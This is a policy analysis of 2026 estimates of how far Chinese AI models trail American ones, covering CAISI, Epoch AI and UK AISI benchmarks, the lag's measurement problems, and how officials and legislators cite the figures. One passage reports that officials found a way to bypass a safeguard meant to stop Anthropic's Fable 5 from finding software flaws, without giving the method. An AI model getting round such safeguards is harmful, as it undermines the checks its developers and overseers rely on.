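CAISI (2026) published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on May 1. DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds, so the 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high.

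On a task that DeepSeek solves 50% of the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time. On a hard task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed almost 60% of the time. On an easy task that DeepSeek solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99% of the time, a difference that many users wouldn't notice.

DeepSeek's score was similar to GPT-5's, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The best American models had thus gained roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points for DeepSeek's score, or about half a month of progress at that rate. The results for each benchmark show that the choice of tests affects the estimated gap much more.

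| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% |
| Three mathematics contests | Mathematics | 96% to 100% | 96% to 97% |

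DeepSeek trailed by more than 30 percentage points on three benchmarks and by no more than 7 on any other. Both models solved nearly every problem in the mathematics contests, so those scores hardly distinguish them.

CAISI found a similar pattern before it began expressing the gap in months. In tests by CAISI (2025), Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics contest but solved 40% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

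The center's next full evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), came out in July. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so the gap was about six months. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of about four months.

At least part of the fall in the gap from eight months to six may come from easier tests, so it doesn't prove that China was catching up. The July report covers four fields instead of five, leaving out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had done especially badly.

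### Objections to CAISI's method

DeepSeek's report gives a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks the company chose, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI could also have exaggerated the gap by choosing tests on which the model did badly. CAISI answers that it committed to its benchmarks in advance. That rules out choosing tests to suit the results, but it doesn't show that weighting five fields equally is the right way to summarize a model's ability. For example, a hacking test is of little use to a business that wants a customer service chatbot.

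A tester can also make an open-weight model look weak by running it with the wrong settings. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own result on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced two of Z.ai's results and used the company's special prompt for mathematics, without which the scores were 5% to 10% lower. These checks are reassuring for question-and-answer tests but less so for tests such as PortBench, where a model works through a long task using software tools, because the results also depend on the program that connects the model to the tools. CAISI used the same basic program for every model, which is fair in one sense but may suit some models better than others.

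Outsiders can't repeat PortBench because CAISI keeps the tasks private to prevent companies from training their models on them. CAISI has said it will publish a detailed description of the test, which would let critics judge the design without seeing the tasks.

CAISI's statistical method is also open to question. It gives each model a single ability score and assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. But Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that the standard tools for this kind of analysis were developed for tests of people. AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and far fewer test takers, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. CAISI estimates the difficulty of each task from the results of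 at most 35 models.

CAISI gives models equal limits on text, but a user with a fixed budget could run a cheaper model more often and keep the best answer. In CAISI's separate cost comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

These objections are good reasons not to treat "eight months" as exact. They give less reason to doubt that there was a gap, because DeepSeek did much worse on three quite different tests and no obvious error by CAISI would explain all three results.

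### Estimates from other researchers

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Like CAISI's formula, the index uses item response theory, but it also accounts for how sharply each benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

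The index can't measure a single model's lag very precisely. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the low end would put the model more than eight months behind, while one at the high end would have put it ahead of every American model in Epoch AI's data for three days, until GPT-5.5 Pro came out. The true uncertainty about the gap is probably smaller, because errors in the index are likely to move the scores of similar models in the same direction.

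*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measures the gap in cybersecurity alone. Testers gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks, from beginner to expert level. They also had the models attack a simulated company network, an exercise that takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on the 70 tasks and nearly seven months behind on the network attack. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. It thinks its results slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

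Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, reports a 2.7% American lead on a leaderboard where people see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The percentage depends on where the scale starts, and it doesn't measure the gap in time. Top models usually score around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. If the leaderboard uses the usual scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Many of the questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so a model with a small lead here could still have a large one on hard tasks.

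Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies US-China technology competition, has gone further and claimed that China has caught up. The claim is defensible for some kinds of work, including parts of coding, but not for frontier AI as a whole.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) contains the most recent calculation. It uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, to compare models from different years on a common scale.

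| Source and date | Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Chinese models with the US frontier | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | Users' preferences | Best American and Chinese models | 2.7% American lead |
| CAISI, May 2026 | 16 benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the US frontier | About 8 months |
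| CAISI, July 2026 | 15 benchmarks | GLM-5.2 with earlier US models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and a simulated network | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 with the US frontier | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Kimi K3 with the US frontier | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
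| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI), October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 with closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Ryan Fedasiuk | Overall judgment | China with the United States | Caught up |

### A gap that grows until the next release

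Raschka measures the gap by counting back from the day an open-weight model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on November 4, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By December 3 no open-weight model had done better, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

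Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Fable 5.1 had changed in those 29 days. A backward-looking gap grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better, then drops suddenly. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot published them on the planned date of July 27 and no other open-weight model overtook Kimi K3 before November, the gap would have reached 194 days on November 3 and fallen to 64 the next day.

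People can therefore make China look close by quoting the gap on release day, or distant by quoting it a few months later. An average over the whole period is more informative. In the example, the average gap while Kimi K3 was the leader would be about 145 days, or nearly five months.

The size of the gap also depends on the starting date. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) dates the model's release to October 23. That was 12 days before Moonshot published the weights, and counting from it would shorten the initial gap to 52 days. The earlier date is better for judging what Chinese developers can do, while the later one is when anyone could download the model.

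### Public tests and unseen tests

Developers may train their models on the questions in a public test, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten months on the private ones. That difference of about four months is two-thirds of the six-month disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek.

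Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. But on PortBench, which Z.ai had never seen, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a similar concern about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *Import AI 465*. He called its scores exceptionally strong but suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to the benchmarks at the expense of more general ability. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so his impression alone would be weak evidence.

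Old tests can also hide the gap, because once the best models solve almost everything, a follower can catch up on the test while remaining behind on harder work, as with CAISI's mathematics contests. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore uses different benchmarks for different periods and sets the best result in each period to 100. On that scale, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. The comparison is valid only for that period, because newer American models had moved on to harder problems.

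American models don't always do better on unseen tests, however. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security built new web applications with hidden flaws and had seven models look for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the only one to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The test didn't include Anthropic's models, and each model worked inside A Security's own system of agents, which may have suited some better than others. But the applications were new, so contamination can't explain every good Chinese result.

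### Kimi K3, field by field

An overall score hides large differences between fields. For example, Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01. But 24 of the 35 measured vision or work as an agent, and none measured cybersecurity, biology or advanced mathematics.

| Kind of work | Kimi K3's result | Comparison |
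|---|---|---|
| Designing web pages | First on a public leaderboard | Ahead of Fable 5 |
| Writing fast code for AI chips | At the frontier | Level with Fable 5 |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro was seven months old |
| Turning browser flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 32% | 76% on average for top US models |
| Attacking a simulated company network | 17 of 32 steps on average | 28.5 steps for top US models |

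The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is running any code the attacker chooses on the target's computer. Kimi K3 never did this in 41 tasks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The best American models did it in 20 on average, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). In the UK AISI and CAISI assessment, Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so it could be dangerous to a small, poorly defended company even though it was well behind the frontier.

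UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so their estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards. This is right for comparing what the two countries' developers can build, but it overstates the help an ordinary user could get from the American models.

Those safeguards may partly explain the gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, the training data would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks requests for it.

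Kimi K3's weakness in cyber is also an unreliable guide to its successor's ability. According to The Next Web, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test where Kimi K3 had scored 33%, and it would have scored 90.5% if Moonshot had not removed cyberattack material from its training. The company closed much of the gap on that test within about three months. CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3, last updated in August, was out of date by the time Congress returned after the election.

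Two general indexes give different estimates of the gap, largely because of the same differences between fields. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Agent and short coding tasks then made up 58% of that index. The estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months came from Epoch AI's index, which covers more kinds of test and accounts for their difficulty. The shorter estimate is a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness, and the longer one to general ability.

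Artificial Analysis has since revised its Intelligence Index, partly by adding a test of how often models make things up. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That puts Kimi 28% below Fable 5.2, the leader on this index. Kimi is only 8% below Fable 5.2 on the company's Progress Index, with 337 points to 368. Percentages from different indexes are therefore a poor way to compare gaps. Converting the gaps into months at least gives them a common unit.

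### Open weights, unreleased models and computing power

The gap between open and closed models can differ from the gap between China and the US, though people often treat them as the same because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from its earlier estimate of three. Both figures are well below the seven months by which it found China had trailed on average since 2023. One reason is that American companies used to publish some of the best open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, was 71 days behind the closed frontier in 2024, by Raschka's measure.

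By December 2026, China led the US by about three months among open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Public releases also show only part of what companies have. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01, but the public got a model of about the same ability, Claude Fable 5, only on June 9. If a Chinese company matches that ability, the gap will be three and a half months longer when counted from Anthropic's internal use than from the public release. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month to the true gap.

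A rule that delayed public releases of American models would shrink the measured gap even if American companies kept the same lead internally. Officials who looked only at public models could then mistake the effect of the rule for Chinese progress.

A gap in months also doesn't measure how much work each country's AI can do. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* (2026) estimates that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, but that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If the two countries had equally good models that needed the same computing power, American companies could run roughly 16 times as many copies, which would be a large advantage in automated research or cyber defense.

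Cheaper models would reduce the advantage, though prices are only a rough guide to the computing power a model needs. A full attempt at UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't get as far. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but is short of the advanced chips needed to turn it into computing power, so the extra electricity helps less than it may seem to.

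### Forecasts of when China will catch up

Forecasts that assume each country will keep improving as it has in the past differ by index. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but never on Epoch AI's index. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to widen to as much as nine months because Chinese companies are finding it harder to get advanced chips and to copy American models.

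Dborin made one such forecast in June 2026, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. He extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap between open and closed models would reach zero on that date. He also averaged the gap over 18 separate benchmarks and found that it had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, the best open-weight model was three months behind, by Raschka's calculation.

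## How officials and legislators use the estimates

On May 21, 2026, President Trump put off signing an order on vetting powerful AI models, saying that the United States had "a very substantial lead" and that the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*). Eight weeks later his adviser David Sacks also argued against government checks, in this case approval of new models, but for the opposite reason, that a Chinese model had almost caught up. Other officials have drawn opposite conclusions from the same Chinese model, and few of them give a figure for the US lead.

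### Who has to measure the gap

The Trump administration gave CAISI the job in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. CAISI lists its tasks as assessing the abilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and any security flaws or foreign influence in adversaries' models. None of these tasks requires it to state the gap between American and Chinese AI in months.

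The plan's instruction to publish is narrower. CAISI is to publish evaluations, "as appropriate", of Chinese frontier models' "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, quoted the passage in an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing on this subject (Khanna 2026).

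"As appropriate" lets officials withhold results, and they have done so. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* that the center tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months while its leaders hesitated. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish again, pointing out that it had shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones (Budd 2026).

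CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the pause either ended quickly for such assessments or never covered them. But the public still sees only the estimates that the department chooses to release, and its secretary also uses those estimates to praise American policy.

### The China AI Power Report Act

Members of Congress have proposed a regular government report. James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Power Report Act* (2025) with Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 47 to 0 on January 21, 2026, The Siasat Daily reports. In August, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which has nearly the same contents. The House bill would have the Commerce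 Secretary report to one committee in each chamber, while the Senate bill would have the Secretaries of Commerce and State report jointly to seven committees.

The first report would be due 180 days after enactment, and others would follow yearly for three years. The Senate text calls for 16 assessments. Five cover chipmaking, from design software to factories and their equipment. Others cover data centers, government funding, humanoid robots, smuggled chips and how well American export controls work.

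The part on models is closest to a measurement of the gap. For each Chinese model that matters most to national security, the secretaries would have to give:

- its size, the computation used to train it, and its results on benchmarks
- its ability to carry out cyberattacks, to work with biology and viruses, and to automate AI research
- a comparison with the most advanced American models
- the chips behind it, and how the developer got them

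The bill doesn't require an estimate of the lag in months. The secretaries therefore avoid an argument about how to calculate one, but members of Congress can keep choosing whichever outside estimate suits them.

In another of the 16 assessments, the secretaries would have to examine how China's restrictions, including censorship, affect the development of its models, and what China does to prevent AI systems from escaping control. This official study could test the assumption, made in the case against safety rules, that Chinese developers face no comparable burden.

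The public might not see the most useful parts of the report. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and the Senate text requires only three things in the unclassified part: the number of AI chips China made in the past year, a projection for the next year, and the spread of Chinese AI technology abroad. The comparison of models could therefore go in the annex. A yearly report would also go out of date quickly. CAISI assessed three leading Chinese models between May and July 2026 alone.

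The sponsors want the report mainly as a guide to export controls. The House text opens with a nonbinding statement that controls should keep up with "China's advancing capabilities". FDD Action (2025), an advocacy group that supports the bill, gives the same purpose. That purpose helps explain the unanimous vote, because members can want to know more about China without imposing any duty on American companies.

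### The same lead, different conclusions

Lutnick has twice used CAISI's results to claim success. On September 30, 2025, when the center published its first comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, he said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The best American model had solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. He concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Jay Obernolte used the same evaluation to argue for CAISI itself. At a House hearing in January 2026, he praised the report and promised a bill to write the center into law, according to the hearing transcript (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*).

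Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was the witness at that hearing. His written testimony, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Kratsios, 2026), describes a comfortable American lead in 2020 and says that "by 2024 the gap had begun to close significantly". He gave no figure and referred only to "our closest competitors". Most of the decline he described happened under President Biden, and he credited Trump with restoring confidence. He asked Congress for "regulatory clarity and certainty". The Siasat Daily's *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action* presented his account of the gap as a warning that China "is rapidly narrowing" the lead. The article may also reflect his spoken answers, but the sentences it quotes are about the years before 2025.

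Conclusions varied most about Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026. The next day, Sacks noted that it ranked first on a web page coding leaderboard and was "scoring at or near the frontier" elsewhere, while Washington was considering whether agencies should approve new models in advance. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

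A week later CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment, and Lutnick posted that Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" (quoted in Damus 2026). Sacks had relied mostly on coding results, where Kimi K3 was strongest, and Lutnick relied on a preliminary test of cyberattacks, where it was weak. The cyberattack test couldn't support Lutnick's broader statement about American leadership, and a leaderboard for web pages is poor evidence that the whole race is nearly lost.

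Legislators asked for more government action, though of different kinds. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick on July 29 that Chinese progress "highlights alarming gaps" (Cotton, 2026). He was worried about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. In a letter of August 13, Khanna put China "potentially only 3-6 months behind" and concluded that CAISI urgently needed a permanent director. The last one, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months.

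Outside analysts also disagreed about how far behind China was. Fedasiuk put the gap at "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* still put the gap at six to eight months and described China as becoming more dependent on American technology.

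Kimi K3 also revived proposals to restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, Sacks opposed these too, arguing that they would mainly help OpenAI and Anthropic. His position is consistent in that he wants fewer rules for both American and Chinese models.

Members of Congress who want tighter export controls also cite a shrinking US lead over China. On June 25, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, discussed chip controls at a Washington think tank. Banks said there that the country must not lose the race (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). Two weeks earlier, he had told a Senate hearing that no contest mattered more for America's future (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next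 revolution in AI race must be in America*). Neither article includes an estimate of the lead.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used its 2025 annual report to urge lawmakers to change the controls on AI chips and oversee them more closely, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). But the commission's research paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) warns that even successful controls on computing power may not stop China from building an advantage out of the data its factories produce. The News International's *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* quotes the commission's view that open models let China innovate "close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints". Readers could conclude from this that the controls are too weak, or that they are aimed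 at the wrong thing.

A large lead can also be a reason for caution, since Dario Amodei's plan for slower development would spend part of it on safety.

The speakers disagree mostly about why the gap changes. If American rules are holding companies back, removing them would widen the lead. If Chinese companies are keeping up by copying American models or smuggling chips, better enforcement would do more. If they are good at research, neither policy would help much. An estimated gap of six months is compatible with all three explanations, so Congress can't use it to choose between these policies.

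### The government's own delays in June

The Trump administration delayed American AI models in the summer of 2026, soon after the president had refused to risk the lead over China. A delay like this should be the strongest test of the objection to regulation.

The order Trump called off on May 21 would have given the government new models up to 90 days before other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. The version he signed on June 2 allowed up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The shorter period and a role for the Commerce Secretary were the main changes.

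The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes access voluntary and rules out using the order to create a licensing requirement. The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to selected partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, though people often describe the period as a wait before public release. The public may have to wait longer. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. China's distance from the frontier is not a factor. The order doesn't name China, though it attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

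Ten days later, on June 12, Lutnick used a much stronger power. He told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

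Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter warned of the models being diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Officials had told Anthropic about a way to bypass a safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws it found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

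The department lifted the controls in stages. In late June it let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30 after a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach forbidden users. Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, and it restored access on July 1, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

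In May the administration cited China as a reason against reviewing American models, and in June as a reason against releasing two of them. The two positions can be reconciled, since Trump was worried about how fast American companies could move and Lutnick was worried about who could use their models. But anyone who believes that a few weeks' delay endangers the American lead should have found the June decision hard to accept.

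Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and that Kessler pointed to CAISI as where the department assesses models. He also said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary program. A company that has seen two competing products disappear overnight may feel pressure to join. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies.

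### What Kimi K3's arrival does and doesn't show

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 15 days after Anthropic's models came back. These dates don't support the claim that regulation lets China catch up.

Only 34 days passed between Lutnick's letter and the announcement. Developers usually need months to build a model of Kimi K3's size, so Moonshot must have done most of the work before the restriction began. The restriction also didn't make Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was, because Fable 5's release date was still June 9 and testers could compare the two models directly in July. The executive order is an even less likely cause, because its 60-day deadline for agencies to design the voluntary program fell on August 1, after Kimi K3 had appeared.

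A rival explanation is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of American models. American officials accuse it of doing so and China's Ministry of Commerce denies it, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). If Fable 5 was among those models, the June restriction would have slowed Moonshot down. The public had access to Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Kimi K3's launch, three in June and 15 in July.

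Anthropic lost 19 days of sales because of the restriction, and its foreign employees couldn't lawfully use its best models for about two weeks. The loss of access may be more serious for the US lead over China, because it could have delayed research on later models. There is no public estimate of how much work the employees lost.

Government pressure may also have led American companies to adopt stricter safeguards. Sacks praised Kimi K3 for fixing 15 security bugs that Fable and OpenAI's Codex had refused to work on. The security expert Alex Stamos replied that the administration had forced this caution on American companies with a "freak out" that Sacks had defended, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. If Stamos is right, a government can make an American product less useful than a Chinese one without reducing the underlying model's capabilities.

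One restriction on one company is a small sample, and it tells Congress little about a rule that would bind every American developer.

### Could a law depend on the gap?

The main safety bills base duties on computing power and, in the FRONTIER Act, on a company's size and the risk a model poses, not on the estimated gap between the US and China. The China AI Power Report Act comes closest to tying rules to that gap, but only for export controls and only in its nonbinding opening.

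Tying safety requirements to estimates of China's lag would have some political appeal. Trump has said that he doesn't mind guardrails as long as they don't leave the country far behind China, and a clause could write that condition into law. For example, Congress could require companies to wait 60 days before releasing a new frontier model if China was at least six months behind, 30 days if it was three to six months behind, and not at all if it was closer. Under that rule, the estimates for Kimi K3 would have led to a wait of 60 days, 30 days or none, depending on which one was used.

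| Estimate of the gap after Kimi K3 | Months | Required wait |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | 6 to 8 | 60 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 | 30 days |
| Experts cited by Khanna | 3 to 6 | 30 days |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 | None |
| Fedasiuk | "A matter of weeks" | None |

Congress would therefore have to name the measure in the law. Even a single measure can give different results for the same model on different dates, because a backward-looking gap grows every day until the follower's next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have triggered no wait on November 4, when it was 64 days behind, but a 30-day wait by November 30.

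The rule would also distort the measurement it depends on. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and have to wait 60 days. Their next public model comes out two months late, so the measured gap falls to about five months and the wait drops to 30 days, even though the companies' internal lead hasn't changed.

People on every side would have reason to influence the result. An American company could keep its best model private until after the measurement to make China look closer and shorten the wait. It would also have less reason to stop Chinese companies from copying its models. A Chinese developer could tune a model to the chosen tests to impress customers, or hold one back to keep its American competitors waiting. The Commerce Department could choose when to publish, as it did with DeepSeek-R1.

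Congress could make all of this harder by using a six-month average, including private tests, counting unreleased American models, and having a body outside the department publish the result on fixed dates. But counting unreleased models would require companies to disclose them, and companies give CAISI access voluntarily.

A general measure of the gap is the wrong one even for a waiting period. A model that can help a novice make a virus is equally dangerous whether China is two months behind or eight, but the gap affects how long a delay can keep that ability out of circulation. If a Chinese open-weight model will offer the same help in a few weeks, holding back the American one prevents less harm, while a gap of eight months gives hospitals and software companies time to prepare. A legislator who wanted to use the gap this way would need a separate estimate for each dangerous ability.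 For Kimi K3, that would have meant considering its ability to carry out cyberattacks and not its ability to build web pages.

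## Chip controls, copied models and talks with Beijing

Congress can try to affect how far China is behind the frontier, as well as measure it. Many members want to preserve or lengthen the American lead by limiting chip sales to China and the copying of American models. Some also want talks that would bind China to safety limits of its own. Either approach could reduce how much ground the US would lose to China by adopting safety rules at home, so these measures attract members who disagree about the rules themselves.

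Suppose, for illustration, that chip controls slowed Chinese developers by an eighth. In a year, those developers would make the progress that now takes them ten and a half months, so they would fall another month and a half behind. The 45-day government review that Senate Democrats want before a model's release would take about as long. A supporter of reviews could therefore see the controls as offsetting the delay from one review a year, while an opponent could vote for the same controls and reject the reviews to keep the whole extra lead.

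The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which restricts chip sales, by 42 to 2 in January (Khawam, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, 2026) and a bill on tracking chips by 42 to 0 in March (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). These bills are easier to support than a frontier safety law partly because the costs fall mainly on chipmakers and foreign companies. AI developers may even gain, since their Chinese competitors would have less computing power. But trade groups that represent major AI companies as well as chipmakers have lobbied hard against the bills, with Anthropic the notable exception, according to Roll Call.

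### The H200 decision and the Nvidia affair

For years both parties supported keeping the best AI chips out of China. The Trump administration moved away from that policy in 2025. It banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall just below the export limits, but reversed the ban a few months later. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200, subject to a 25% US tariff.

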